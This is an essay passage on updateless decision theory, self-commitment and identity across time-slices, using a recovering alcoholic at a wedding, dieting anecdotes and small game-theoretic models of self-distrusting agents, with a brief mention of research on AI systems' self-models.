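A later version, UDT2, is for agents that don't have time to work out a complete policy. The agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for the policy that best serves its utility function, and then applies that policy to its present situation. Richard Ngo, who mentored the project behind *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, noticed that this agent gives up its current beliefs but keeps its current utility function. He found that suspicious, because if an agent goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is, it is unclear how it would know what it cares about.

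Ngo first considered letting the earlier agent choose a policy for every utility function it might later have. This would require the agent to weigh the interests of its possible later selves against each other, and there is no standard way to do that. He then proposed that the agent return to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs, including its preferences about how its values should change. It would use these to choose both a policy and a way of forming its later values. Ngo conceded that it seems odd for an earlier self to tell you to want something else, but he doubted that this was odder than letting it tell you what to do. He presented this as a quick thought, and said it had mainly made him doubt the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

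His proposal is still the version that fits the woman at the wedding. If she goes back to what she wanted five days ago, she refuses the wine, even if she is the bride's sister and nobody's prediction depends on her.

One participant in the discussion replied that people who worked on UDT2 had assumed that an agent's preferences never change. On this view, any difference between the agent's current and original utility functions is a fault, and returning to the original preserves what the agent first wanted. Ngo's change would then be hardly a change, but this reasoning applies to people only if they have original preferences to return to.

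Another participant thought the existing theory could already cover changing values. The agent could have a single fixed goal and be unsure what serves it. A new desire, such as a craving, would then be one more observation, and the woman could have a policy of refusing wine when she craves it. A comment in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* similarly describes learning as reacting to new information the way your past self would want you to. A sudden taste for opera might be new evidence about what makes the woman happy. But she knew last week that she would crave the wine, so she learns nothing new from the craving about whether drinking would be good for her.

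This is the neatest way to apply the theory to her, but it assumes that a craving only gives her information and doesn't change what she wants. Someone who thinks she really prefers the wine for those few minutes will say that this approach resolves the conflict by leaving out that preference.

The participant who suggested this reply didn't much like it, because it would lead the agent into strange bargains. In Ngo's example, you want paperclips but live in a world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop-lover says that, before finding out which kind of world this was, he committed to giving all his resources to paperclip-lovers if paperclips turned out to be the easy ones, provided they would do the same for him. He now asks for all your resources, and an updateless agent would hand them over. Ngo was content with that result, while the other participant took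 it as a sign that expected utility is the wrong tool for values that are still forming. Such a bargain could also go badly for the woman. If her earlier selves agreed to favour whichever desire was easier to satisfy, her desire for the glass of wine on the tray might well win over her desire for lifelong sobriety.

### Which earlier self has authority

Anyone who adopts Ngo's proposal to follow an earlier standpoint has to decide how far back to go, because the proposal doesn't specify which one. Five days before the wedding, the woman prefers to stay sober. Ten hours before, she already values the wine slightly more, at 42.4 against 41.4. Seven years before, she was drinking, and her policy may have been to continue.

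A computer program has an obvious starting point, since someone wrote it and gave it a utility function. The nearest human equivalent might be childhood, but few people would let their ten-year-old self decide how they should live. Choosing the standpoint that now seems wisest is no better, because at the tray she may think she was too strict last week.

Ngo's suggestion that preferences about one's own values should count helps somewhat. Many heavy drinkers wish they didn't want to drink. If the woman was one of them seven years ago, her earlier self would have approved of the change, so her earlier and present selves both support refusing. But if she was happy as she was, her old preferences about her values count against her sobriety, and someone who follows them would have to regard the last six years as a departure from what she really wanted.

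Several writers have tried to give the present self more say. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent who becomes aware of possibilities it had never thought of should revise its starting beliefs, then follow the policy it now thinks it should have adopted at the outset. A woman who began drinking at eighteen without considering that she might become dependent could use this to set aside the plans she made then. But the proposal only covers possibilities the agent was unaware of, so she could not use it to set aside those plans because of how much she liked wine, which she already knew.

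*Choosing for changing selves* treats a person as a collective of selves, in which the present self decides for the rest until the next one takes over. The present self should take the values of future selves into account, though it may give its own a little more weight, and the values of past selves may count too. A woman who drank for fifteen years and has been sober for six has more past selves who chose to drink than who chose to stay sober. Her future selves could outweigh them, but what they will want depends partly on whether she drinks tonight.

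*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes describing such theories as advice to cooperate with your past self rather than as theories of rational decision. The advice stays the same, but this description makes the difficulty easier to see. People usually choose whom they cooperate with, and a recovering alcoholic has good reason not to cooperate with the self who hid bottles in the laundry basket.

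In practice she probably chooses last week's standpoint because it agrees with how she has lived for six years and with how she expects to feel tomorrow. Those are Bratman's reasons for trusting a policy. If she relies on them, she needs a view about which of her attitudes represent where she stands before she can use an updateless procedure, and that view explains much of what others attribute to identity.

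### Attempts to live by the theory

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits a related theory, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, with helping him lose 100 pounds. Under that theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, everywhere that computation happens. Mowshowitz used to stop for garlic knots at a pizzeria on his way home from class. One day he asked himself whether he would give up the knots if he could enjoy the full effect of never having eaten them that same day. The answer was clearly yes, and he never bought a snack there again.

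He then set a fixed amount for each meal, cut out snacks, ate two meals a day instead of three, weighed himself daily, and followed stricter rules whenever his weight rose. When he felt tempted, he reminded himself that he would make the same decision next time, so he was in effect deciding what he would always do.

His question about the garlic knots removes the delay that causes preferences to reverse. If the woman at the wedding treated the wine and the benefit of sobriety as though both came at once, she would compare 60 with 100 and refuse the wine. Taken literally, the question is also rather updateless, because it leaves out what Mowshowitz knew, which was that he had eaten the knots for months and no decision that afternoon could give him the body of someone who hadn't.

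His story is weak evidence that the theory works. He had changed his eating before he heard of the theory, and only later recognised that he had been reasoning that way. He made several changes at once, any of which might have been enough. He also lists advantages that most dieters lack, including unusually strong willpower and a liking for rules, and says that diets like his almost never work. One reader replied that the same thought had got him to floss every night, while another had often had the thought and still put things off. The replies may also be skewed towards successes, because people who tried it and failed had little reason to write in.

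Hammertime, an online course of self-improvement exercises, raises three objections to this way of living. The first is that a person's inner states shift. Its author compares the mind to a group of spirits, each concerned with something like hunger, friendship or justice. Only one or two are active at a time. He was in a spiteful mood for a day after watching a whole season of *Game of Thrones* on a flight. The spirit that makes a resolution can't decide for the absent ones, so the woman's plan for a sober evening may have little influence on what she does when she is offered wine.

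Another objection is that the theory asks you to choose as you would in all similar situations, but people define "similar" to suit themselves. The woman can decide that weddings are different. Clear boundaries between cases help, though the author doubts that anyone can foresee every difference that will later seem important.

The author also points out that actions change the person who performs them. Each voluntary act makes the next one of its kind less frightening or unpleasant, whether or not the person wants that. A computer program stays the same after it returns an output, but a woman who takes a drink may find the second one easier to accept, and so may no longer be the agent whose policy she was choosing.

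Hammertime therefore offers a weaker rule, which is to act as if each decision earned you ten percent of the value of repeating it indefinitely. In its example, going to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day and 10 fewer each day after that, so after ten days and a total of 550 units, it takes none. By then you will have gone in many different moods, so most of the spirits will have agreed to it.

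For the woman at the wedding, this rule has the same effect as a ten-point drop in her chance of later sobriety, so she refuses only if about 62 or more evenings are at stake. The result depends heavily on the percentage, which the author made up and calls irrelevant. One reader guessed that his own figure was closer to one percent. At the tray, she values even sixty more years of evenings at only about 333, and one percent of that is 3.3, less than the 10 she gains by drinking.

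Another reader warned that the full-strength rule can be demoralizing. If every choice stands for all later ones, missing one visit to the gym seems to prove that you are someone who never goes, and you may well stop. Marlatt and Gordon described the same reaction in people who lapse after giving up alcohol. The reader thought that many people should first learn the opposite lesson, that one missed visit doesn't stand for all the later ones.

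### Whether dieting needs updatelessness

Mowshowitz's reminder that he would decide the same way next time relies on a correlation between similar choices. An agent can use such correlations without being updateless. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two by writing down what each theory tells an agent to maximise:

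Causal: expected utility, given do(action) and observations

Evidential: expected utility, given action and observations

Functional: expected utility, given do(policy)

"Do" means that the agent imagines setting the action or policy from outside, so that it gives no evidence about what led to it. MacDermott and colleagues define updatelessness as leaving out the observations, which only the functional theory does.

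In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who runs the same source code, an evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate. This correlation is enough even though the agent updates on everything it has observed. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the same agent takes both boxes, because it can already see the million and its choice gives no further evidence about whether the money is there. Only an updateless agent takes only the million and leaves the thousand.

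A dieter's later choices are like the twin's, because he hasn't seen them yet. If eating the garlic knots today is a sign that he will eat them all year, an evidential agent can count the whole year of them against eating them now, even though he knows he is hungry and standing outside the pizzeria. If eating them today also makes him more likely to eat them tomorrow, through habit or lost confidence, then even a causal agent can count part of the year, as Ainslie's bargain assumes. One of Mowshowitz's readers said that causal and updateless agents would behave the same way here.

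Updatelessness would matter to a dieter who already knew how his later choices would turn out. Suppose a reliable predictor shows him a certificate stating that he will eat sensibly for the rest of his life. She issues it only to people she expects to refuse the knots even after reading it. An evidential dieter reads the certificate, concludes that today's knots are harmless, and eats them, so he is unlikely to have received it. An updateless dieter refuses the knots even after reading the certificate. Real dieters don't get certificates, but someone who feels sure he has beaten a habit for good is in a similar position, and people often allow themselves an exception then.

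DiGiovanni explains ordinary willpower without appealing to updatelessness. If you work yourself up to go to the gym, then by the time you arrive, your momentum and your hopes of getting fit make exercising less unpleasant than going home. Your earlier self succeeded by changing what your later self wanted. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine working himself up in the same way to leave money in an open box.

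An honest forecast of their own behavior may be all a person needs to keep a commitment. *Decision points and utility* reports that its author has never slept in for five minutes and then got up. When the alarm rings, the real choice is between getting up and sleeping all morning, and choosing a short nap means sleeping all morning while falsely expecting to get up soon. For some alcoholics, "just one glass" is a false option of the same kind. But the author tests the forecast against new evidence every morning, while a woman six years sober has to rely on what a single glass used to lead to before she quit.

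## Modelling identity as coordination between time-slices

An honest forecast of your own behaviour can also keep you stuck. Dean, an overworked character in *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he rested. Since he never goes to bed early, he never finds out whether he is right. The essay formally models agents like him, whose time-slices want the same thing but don't trust one another to pursue it. It conjectures that a shared identity could make forecasts of their own behaviour unnecessary.

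### A stable pattern that serves nobody

In the model, an agent chooses from the same short list of actions at every step, for ever. Each action has a utility, and the agent values a sequence of actions by adding up their utilities with exponential discounting. A time-slice is a rule that takes the history of actions so far and returns the next action. The agent is the list of these rules, one for each step.

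Each slice also assigns probabilities to the rules that each later slice might follow, and uses them to work out how much reward to expect from each action. A slice is a reward maximiser if, given these probabilities and the history so far, no other rule in its place would give it a higher expected reward. The essay calls an agent locally rational if all its slices are reward maximisers. Local rationality is a version of the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

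A locally rational agent can still do badly. Suppose there are three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Each slice plays 1 if all earlier slices did, and 0 otherwise.

| What a slice plays | What its successors play | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for ever | 10 |
| 2 | 0 for ever | 2 |
| 0 | 0 for ever | 0 |

Each slice therefore does best to play 1, and its beliefs about its successors are correct. The agent ends up with 10, although it would get 20 if every slice played 2. The essay suggests that such an agent identifies as paranoid. It sticks to a strict routine because it expects to lose everything if it relaxes.

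In this example, only a fairly patient agent gets stuck. If each step counted for less than half as much as the one before, playing 1 for ever would be worth less than 2, so a slice would take the 2 and accept the zeros that followed.

Dean fits this model better than Charlie, who stays up because none of her slices will accept the guilt of resting after a lax day. Suppose going to bed early tonight would bring 3 units of guilt, but would break the cycle and make every later day better by 1 unit. With the same discounting, those later days are worth 9, so a slice in the essay's model would go to bed. Charlie gets stuck only if she gives extra weight to the present. If she counts everything after tonight at 30% of its value, breaking the cycle is worth only 2.7 to her, less than the 3 units of guilt. She would be happy for tomorrow's Charlie to do it, since tonight she counts tomorrow's guilt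 as 0.8 and the benefit that follows as 2.4. But tomorrow's Charlie will also prefer to leave it to the next night.

### Whether the slices would carry out the threat

The paranoid agent plays 1 because its slices expect their successors to punish anything else. The essay raises the question of whether the others would really play 0 for ever if one slice tested the threat by playing 2.

Game theorists test such threats by asking whether a pattern is subgame perfect, meaning it is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur. By the one-shot deviation principle, a pattern passes if no slice, after any history, can gain by changing its action once while all the others keep to the pattern. The paranoid pattern fails because, once a slice has played 2, a later slice gets nothing if it plays 0 as threatened but gets 2 if it plays 2 instead. Its successors can't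 punish it any further, because they were going to play 0 anyway.

No other wasteful pattern passes in this game. Let W be the lowest value that a pattern gives a slice after any history. A slice can always play 2, which gives it 2 now and at least W from the next step on. In a subgame-perfect pattern, every slice does at least that well, so

W ≥ 2 + 0.9W

which means that W is at least 20, the most the agent can get. If all the slices have the same exponentially discounted utility, remember the history and know how their successors will respond, they always play 2.

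The slices can get stuck again if they don't see one another's choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. An agent that follows version 1.0 of updateless decision theory chooses one action at a time, so it presses green only if it thinks the other turn is more than one-third likely to be green. If it thinks green is less likely than that, it can end up pressing red both times and earning only $5. Neither turn threatens the other, so this problem doesn't depend on whether the agent would carry out a threat.

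Dean is in a better position than this agent, because tomorrow he will remember whether he went to bed early. If distrust is his only problem, one early night should solve it, since the rested Dean will see that his earlier self did his part and will want to work. If he rests and still doesn't work, he probably gives too much weight to the present, as Charlie does.

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* disputes that subgame perfection is the right test, on the grounds that it makes sense only for agents who reconsider once somebody calls their bluff. Agents who could fix their whole policy at the start might as well include threats in it. People also carry out threats that no longer benefit them, for instance out of vengefulness, and they build more punishment into prisons and schools than its good effects would justify. People sometimes in effect carry out threats against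 themselves, as when a woman has one drink, decides that she has ruined everything and finishes the bottle.

The essay proposes that an agent's identity determines which threats it can credibly make. The paranoid agent's threat would be credible if it distrusted itself so deeply that it was knowingly willing to punish itself forever. In the 0, 1, 2 example, suppose that after a breach, any slice that played 1 or 2 would feel that it didn't deserve the reward, and that this feeling lowered its utility by more than 2. Playing 0 would then be its best choice. Identity would make the threat credible here, but by changing what the slices want.

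Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present, doesn't justify the paranoid pattern. Playing 2 is best today and on every later day, so a time-slice that overweights today still has no reason to play anything else.

In the wedding case, by contrast, the best pattern requires a sacrifice now. A slice that expects all later slices to drink whatever happens will drink too, so drinking every time is subgame perfect, which makes a threat to drink credible. If every slice refuses as long as nobody has drunk, and drinks once somebody has, the threat is enough to stop a slice that takes ten evenings into account in a series with no known end.

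Hyperbolic discounting thus leaves the woman with the two stable patterns of Ainslie's bargain, where the simpler game had one. Identity could settle which she follows, and it might also strengthen the threat that deters a lapse. After a lapse, all the later slices would do better to forgive it and start again. If tonight's slice expects them to, it has little to fear from drinking. But a woman who thinks of herself as someone who hasn't had a drink in six years can't restore that record by forgiving herself.

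### Identity in place of forecasts

The essay conjectures that some locally rational agents have a shared identity that all their time-slices can be seen as respecting. Slices that respect it no longer have to work out what their successors will do, because they can rely on the identity as a Schelling fence. The essay's recovering alcoholic is meant as an example.

The forecasts that identity would replace are more complicated than the ones in the model. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1967 that the rational choice in a game depends on what the players believe about one another's beliefs. Game theorists often assume that all players are rational, that they all know this, that they all know that they know it, and so on without end. The essay's model leaves out these layers and gives each slice beliefs directly about its successors' rules. According to the essay, a planned extension will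 add them, and this should be easier than in ordinary games because the beliefs only have to run forward in time. Tomorrow's slice doesn't have to guess what tonight's slice did. With a shared identity, the woman wouldn't need to ask what Saturday's slice will expect of Sunday's, only to believe that both will think of themselves as sober.

A Schelling fence usually applies to people who can't talk to each other, such as two strangers who must meet in New York without arranging a place and both think of Grand Central Station. Time-slices can communicate through memory and written notes, at least in one direction. The essay answers that communication isn't much use without trust. That seems right for a note promising "I'll stay sober next week", which is easy to write. A woman who relapsed four times may have written one before each relapse, whereas a record of six sober years is harder to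 fake.

Proving the conjecture requires a definition of identity that excludes some patterns of action. The simplest identity the essay mentions is an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of actions, much as people live by routines. But any pattern, including the paranoid one, can be described as "I am the kind of agent that does this", and if every pattern counts as an identity, the conjecture is trivially true. One could require an identity to have a short description. With three actions, there are 29,524 histories an agent might face in its first ten steps, and a complete pattern gives an action for each. "I always play 2" covers them all. "I always play 1" is equally short but doesn't specify what to do after somebody has played 2, and the paranoid agent's stability depends entirely on that.

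The definition should also distinguish agents that use an identity from agents that only act as if they had one. Ideally, for an agent that uses an identity, changing a time-slice's beliefs about what kind of agent it is would change what it does, even if its forecasts stayed the same.

A proof would also need an account of which identities are salient, meaning that they stand out enough for all the slices to settle on them. In the example, the obvious identity is "I always play 2", since 2 has the highest payoff, so a theory based on salience would predict that the agent avoids the trap. It could explain the paranoid agent only if the past also makes an identity salient, so that an agent that has always played 1 finds it natural to continue. But then identity would preserve bad habits as well as good ones. The essay suggests defining how similar actions or slices are, which might help to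 explain why, for instance, the line between no drinks and one is clearer than the line between three and four.

According to the essay, identity should also save computation, and a proof would have to quantify the saving. An agent can already save computation by remembering a pattern it has worked out, so the additional saving from identity would have to come in new situations where the identity still applies but the remembered pattern does not.

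In a comment on *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a reader suggests that a consistent self-model also makes it easier for an agent to predict its own actions and plan around them, so there may be more pressure towards consistency than the model implies. This could help explain why people have stable identities, but not why they have good ones, since the paranoid agent is also perfectly predictable.

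The essay's larger aim is to understand which self-models AI systems are likely to adopt. *The Artificial Self* holds that these self-models influence what AI systems do but are often incoherent. In the experiments in *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, language models given a self-contradictory identity rated it above every alternative in 36 of 48 comparisons, though two of the five models accounted for most of this result.

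### Proofs that an agent can trust itself

Demski and colleagues have proved results close to those needed for the conjecture. They define one time-slice as trusting another if it wouldn't modify the other when given the chance. By this definition, a woman who gives her friend the key to the drinks cabinet doesn't trust the later slice of herself that will want to open it.

Demski and colleagues show that an agent following version 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The proof is short, but they find it unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen an action for every situation has no later decisions to trust. Real agents have to do some new thinking when they reach a situation, so their earlier slices can't know exactly what they will do.

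Version 1.0 more realistically chooses one action at a time. But it can get stuck on the red button, and an agent that foresaw this would want to change itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, then prove that the agent trusts itself. They concede that this explains very little, because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their best result covers an agent that knows only that its later slices will decide by the same procedure, not which actions they will choose. From this and several other assumptions, they prove that the agent has no reason to modify those slices. One of the assumptions is quite demanding, because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

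Knowing how your later slices decide, without knowing what they will decide, is close to shared identity in the conjecture's sense. The woman at the wedding can't predict every offer of a drink, but she may be sure that she will respond to all of them as a sober person. The theorems don't apply to her directly, though, because they assume that all the slices have the same utility function. Hers differ on whether a drink within reach is better than staying sober, so the slice that accepted the invitation would modify the one at the tray if it could.

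### Loyalty to one's past self

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a psychological account of how someone might come to behave like an updateless agent. Schmied begins with a blackmailer who predicts people almost perfectly and threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. You would therefore benefit from committing in advance to refuse. Schmied suggests doing this for all such cases at once, by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment.

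In Parfit's hitchhiker case, someone who has made this change pays the driver. Once in the city, he would like to keep the money and still thinks paying is irrational, but he can't imagine walking away. "I guess this is just the kind of guy I am," he thinks. Schmied describes the change as a new sense of acting correctly, which means being loyal to one's past self.

The hardest case for this loyalty is Bomb, which Schmied adapts from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a real bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, put the real bomb there only if he expected you to take the right-hand box on seeing it. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will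 ever predict you again.

Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box even when the bomb is in it. Someone with that policy almost always finds the box empty and has nothing to clean. Judged from before the prediction, the policy is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up glitter. Schmied reports that Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, calls the recommendation "insane".

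Schmied imagines a person who has made the great commitment and now sees the bomb. He panics, cries and reaches for the right-hand box, but can't take it. He thinks he would hate himself and could never live with having betrayed his past self. After another hour, he takes the bomb.

If he is avoiding self-hatred, he is weighing consequences, and he must expect the hatred to be worse than burning to death. More plausibly, his loyalty is a limit that rules out the right-hand box altogether. His case is much more extreme than that of the woman at the wedding, because he gets nothing for his loyalty, while she will be glad tomorrow that she refused the wine. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could be this loyal, but he thinks people form weaker attachments of the same kind all the time. For example, having told yourself to get up early can be what gets you up the next morning.

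Schwarz writes that by committing yourself, you would turn your future self into an automaton that simply executes your plan and no longer makes a decision based on what it knows and wants. Schmied's character spends more than an hour deciding, so he hasn't committed himself in Schwarz's sense. If he could still take the other box, a critic can ask whether he ought to.

Schmied would answer that decision theory can still call the choice irrational. He suggests that decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how to make our future selves irrational in useful ways. Wei Dai objects to this division in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks getting the meaning of "rational" right matters more than making the theory's advice easier to accept. In his view, people shouldn't concede that they ought to make their later selves irrational until they have ruled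 out a better account of rationality, on which one should always do what is rational.

Schmied replied that he meant the idea mainly as a way to talk to people who reject updatelessness, and that he doesn't think it ultimately works. Dai worried that it would win agreement in the short run but cause more confusion later. This dispute is about justification, so it has little bearing on what causes the woman's refusal.

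The great commitment is also vaguer than it sounds. Schmied calls it tautologically good, but it doesn't specify which earlier self to follow or how to deal with other people who have made it too. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to taking $9 in every game in which two people must agree on how to split $10. If two people with that commitment played each other, neither would get anything.

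### Commitments that stop learning

Ngo has compared an agent to a group of subagents that vote on what to do. In this picture, making a commitment means that one subagent keeps its vote but stops learning. The burden on the agent depends on how often that subagent votes stupidly and how much space it takes to store. Ngo thinks the storage burden is probably small for an agent that keeps getting smarter.

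Suppose that in her first sober year the woman formed a part like this, which adds 20 to the value of refusing any drink. At the wedding, refusing is then worth 70 to her and the wine 60. If she took a pill that removed all risk of relapse, the rest of her would see less danger in drinking, but this part would still add 20 to refusing. It would also count against taking a spoonful of cough medicine that contained alcohol. A strong enough craving could still outweigh it, so it makes her less likely to drink but doesn't rule drinking out.

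Ngo sees a parallel with beliefs and fears that people can't unlearn. A fixed fear of death helps people survive, and children who learn a culture's rules early enough may follow them even when they later have other options. Someone who always gets furious when others mistreat him is harder to mistreat. Ngo says, provocatively, that trauma is evolution's way of implementing updateless decision theory, though he considers this only a small part of the explanation. He adds that trauma does people a lot of harm, and that updateless commitments have the same fault because agents make them before they know of better alternatives.

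### When an identity should give way

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents, argues that any agent faces a trade-off between learning and holding firm. An agent that responds to new information can adapt and correct its mistakes, but others may exploit the way it responds. It would be harder to exploit if it ignored the information.

His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Say Alice gets 2 if only the other driver swerves, 0 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent can predict her policy and will choose his best response to it, while a reckless one never swerves.

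| What Alice does if the other driver keeps going | Against a normal driver | Against a reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 2, because he foresees this and swerves | −10 |
| Swerves | 0, because he foresees this and keeps going | 0 |

Keeping going is the better policy for Alice as long as fewer than one driver in six is reckless. If one in ten is reckless, her average payoff from this policy is 0.8. Swerving only for the reckless drivers would raise her average to 1.8 if she could tell them apart from normal ones, but then normal drivers would have a reason to act reckless.

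If both drivers commit themselves to keep going, they crash. Each has a reason to commit as early as possible, before she learns something about the other that would make her want to swerve. It doesn't help to learn everything first and then decide which information to use, since that decision would depend on the information too. Soto concludes that there is no general rule for what an agent should ignore. The answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs, though some kinds of information may usually be safe to use.

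*Open-minded updatelessness* considers an Alice who has never thought of reckless drivers. She plans to keep going, sees the other driver keep going too, and only then realises that he may be reckless. A closed-minded agent would stick to the plan, but an open-minded one revises her starting beliefs and swerves if she now thinks she should have put the chance of a reckless driver at 30%.

A driver who swerves once it occurs to her that the other driver may be reckless avoids a crash if he is, but a normal driver who foresees this can keep going just to make her think of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both follow the policy it now thinks would have been best from the outset and avoid this kind of exploitation. The paper considers an agent that refuses to change course whenever doing so would let others exploit it, but favours one that does change course,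 even though others can sometimes exploit it. It leaves open whether agents should be equally open-minded about their values.

A recovering alcoholic can face the same difficulty without any opponent. Suppose her doctor prescribes a medicine that contains alcohol, a case she never considered when she gave up drinking. If she asks what rule she would have adopted had she thought of it, she may well conclude that it would have allowed medicine. But at the wedding it may strike her that she never considered toasts to a close friend either. A craving can bring up new considerations just when they favour a drink, much as the normal driver puts reckless drivers into Alice's mind. She has reason to trust the thought about medicine more, because it came from her doctor. She also has reason to leave the question of toasts for an evening when nobody is offering her a drink.

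Demski and colleagues offer a more general test. They change counterfactual mugging so that the payment is $10, the prize is $100, the coin may be biased, and you see some practice flips first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing the flips you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor considers what you would do after every sequence you might have seen, you should ignore the flips you saw and treat the coin as fair. An updateless agent should therefore use information in the ordinary way unless its response to that information affects how it fares in other possible situations, or how likely those situations are.

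By this test, the woman can act on the news that the waiter's glasses contain only grape juice, since taking one doesn't weaken her reason to refuse on evenings when they contain wine. She shouldn't act on the news that tonight's craving is unusually strong. If she is someone who drinks when a craving is strong enough, she can expect to drink on other evenings too, and she has less reason to abstain on any of them. The medicine is harder to judge, because taking it affects later evenings only if she counts it as drinking.
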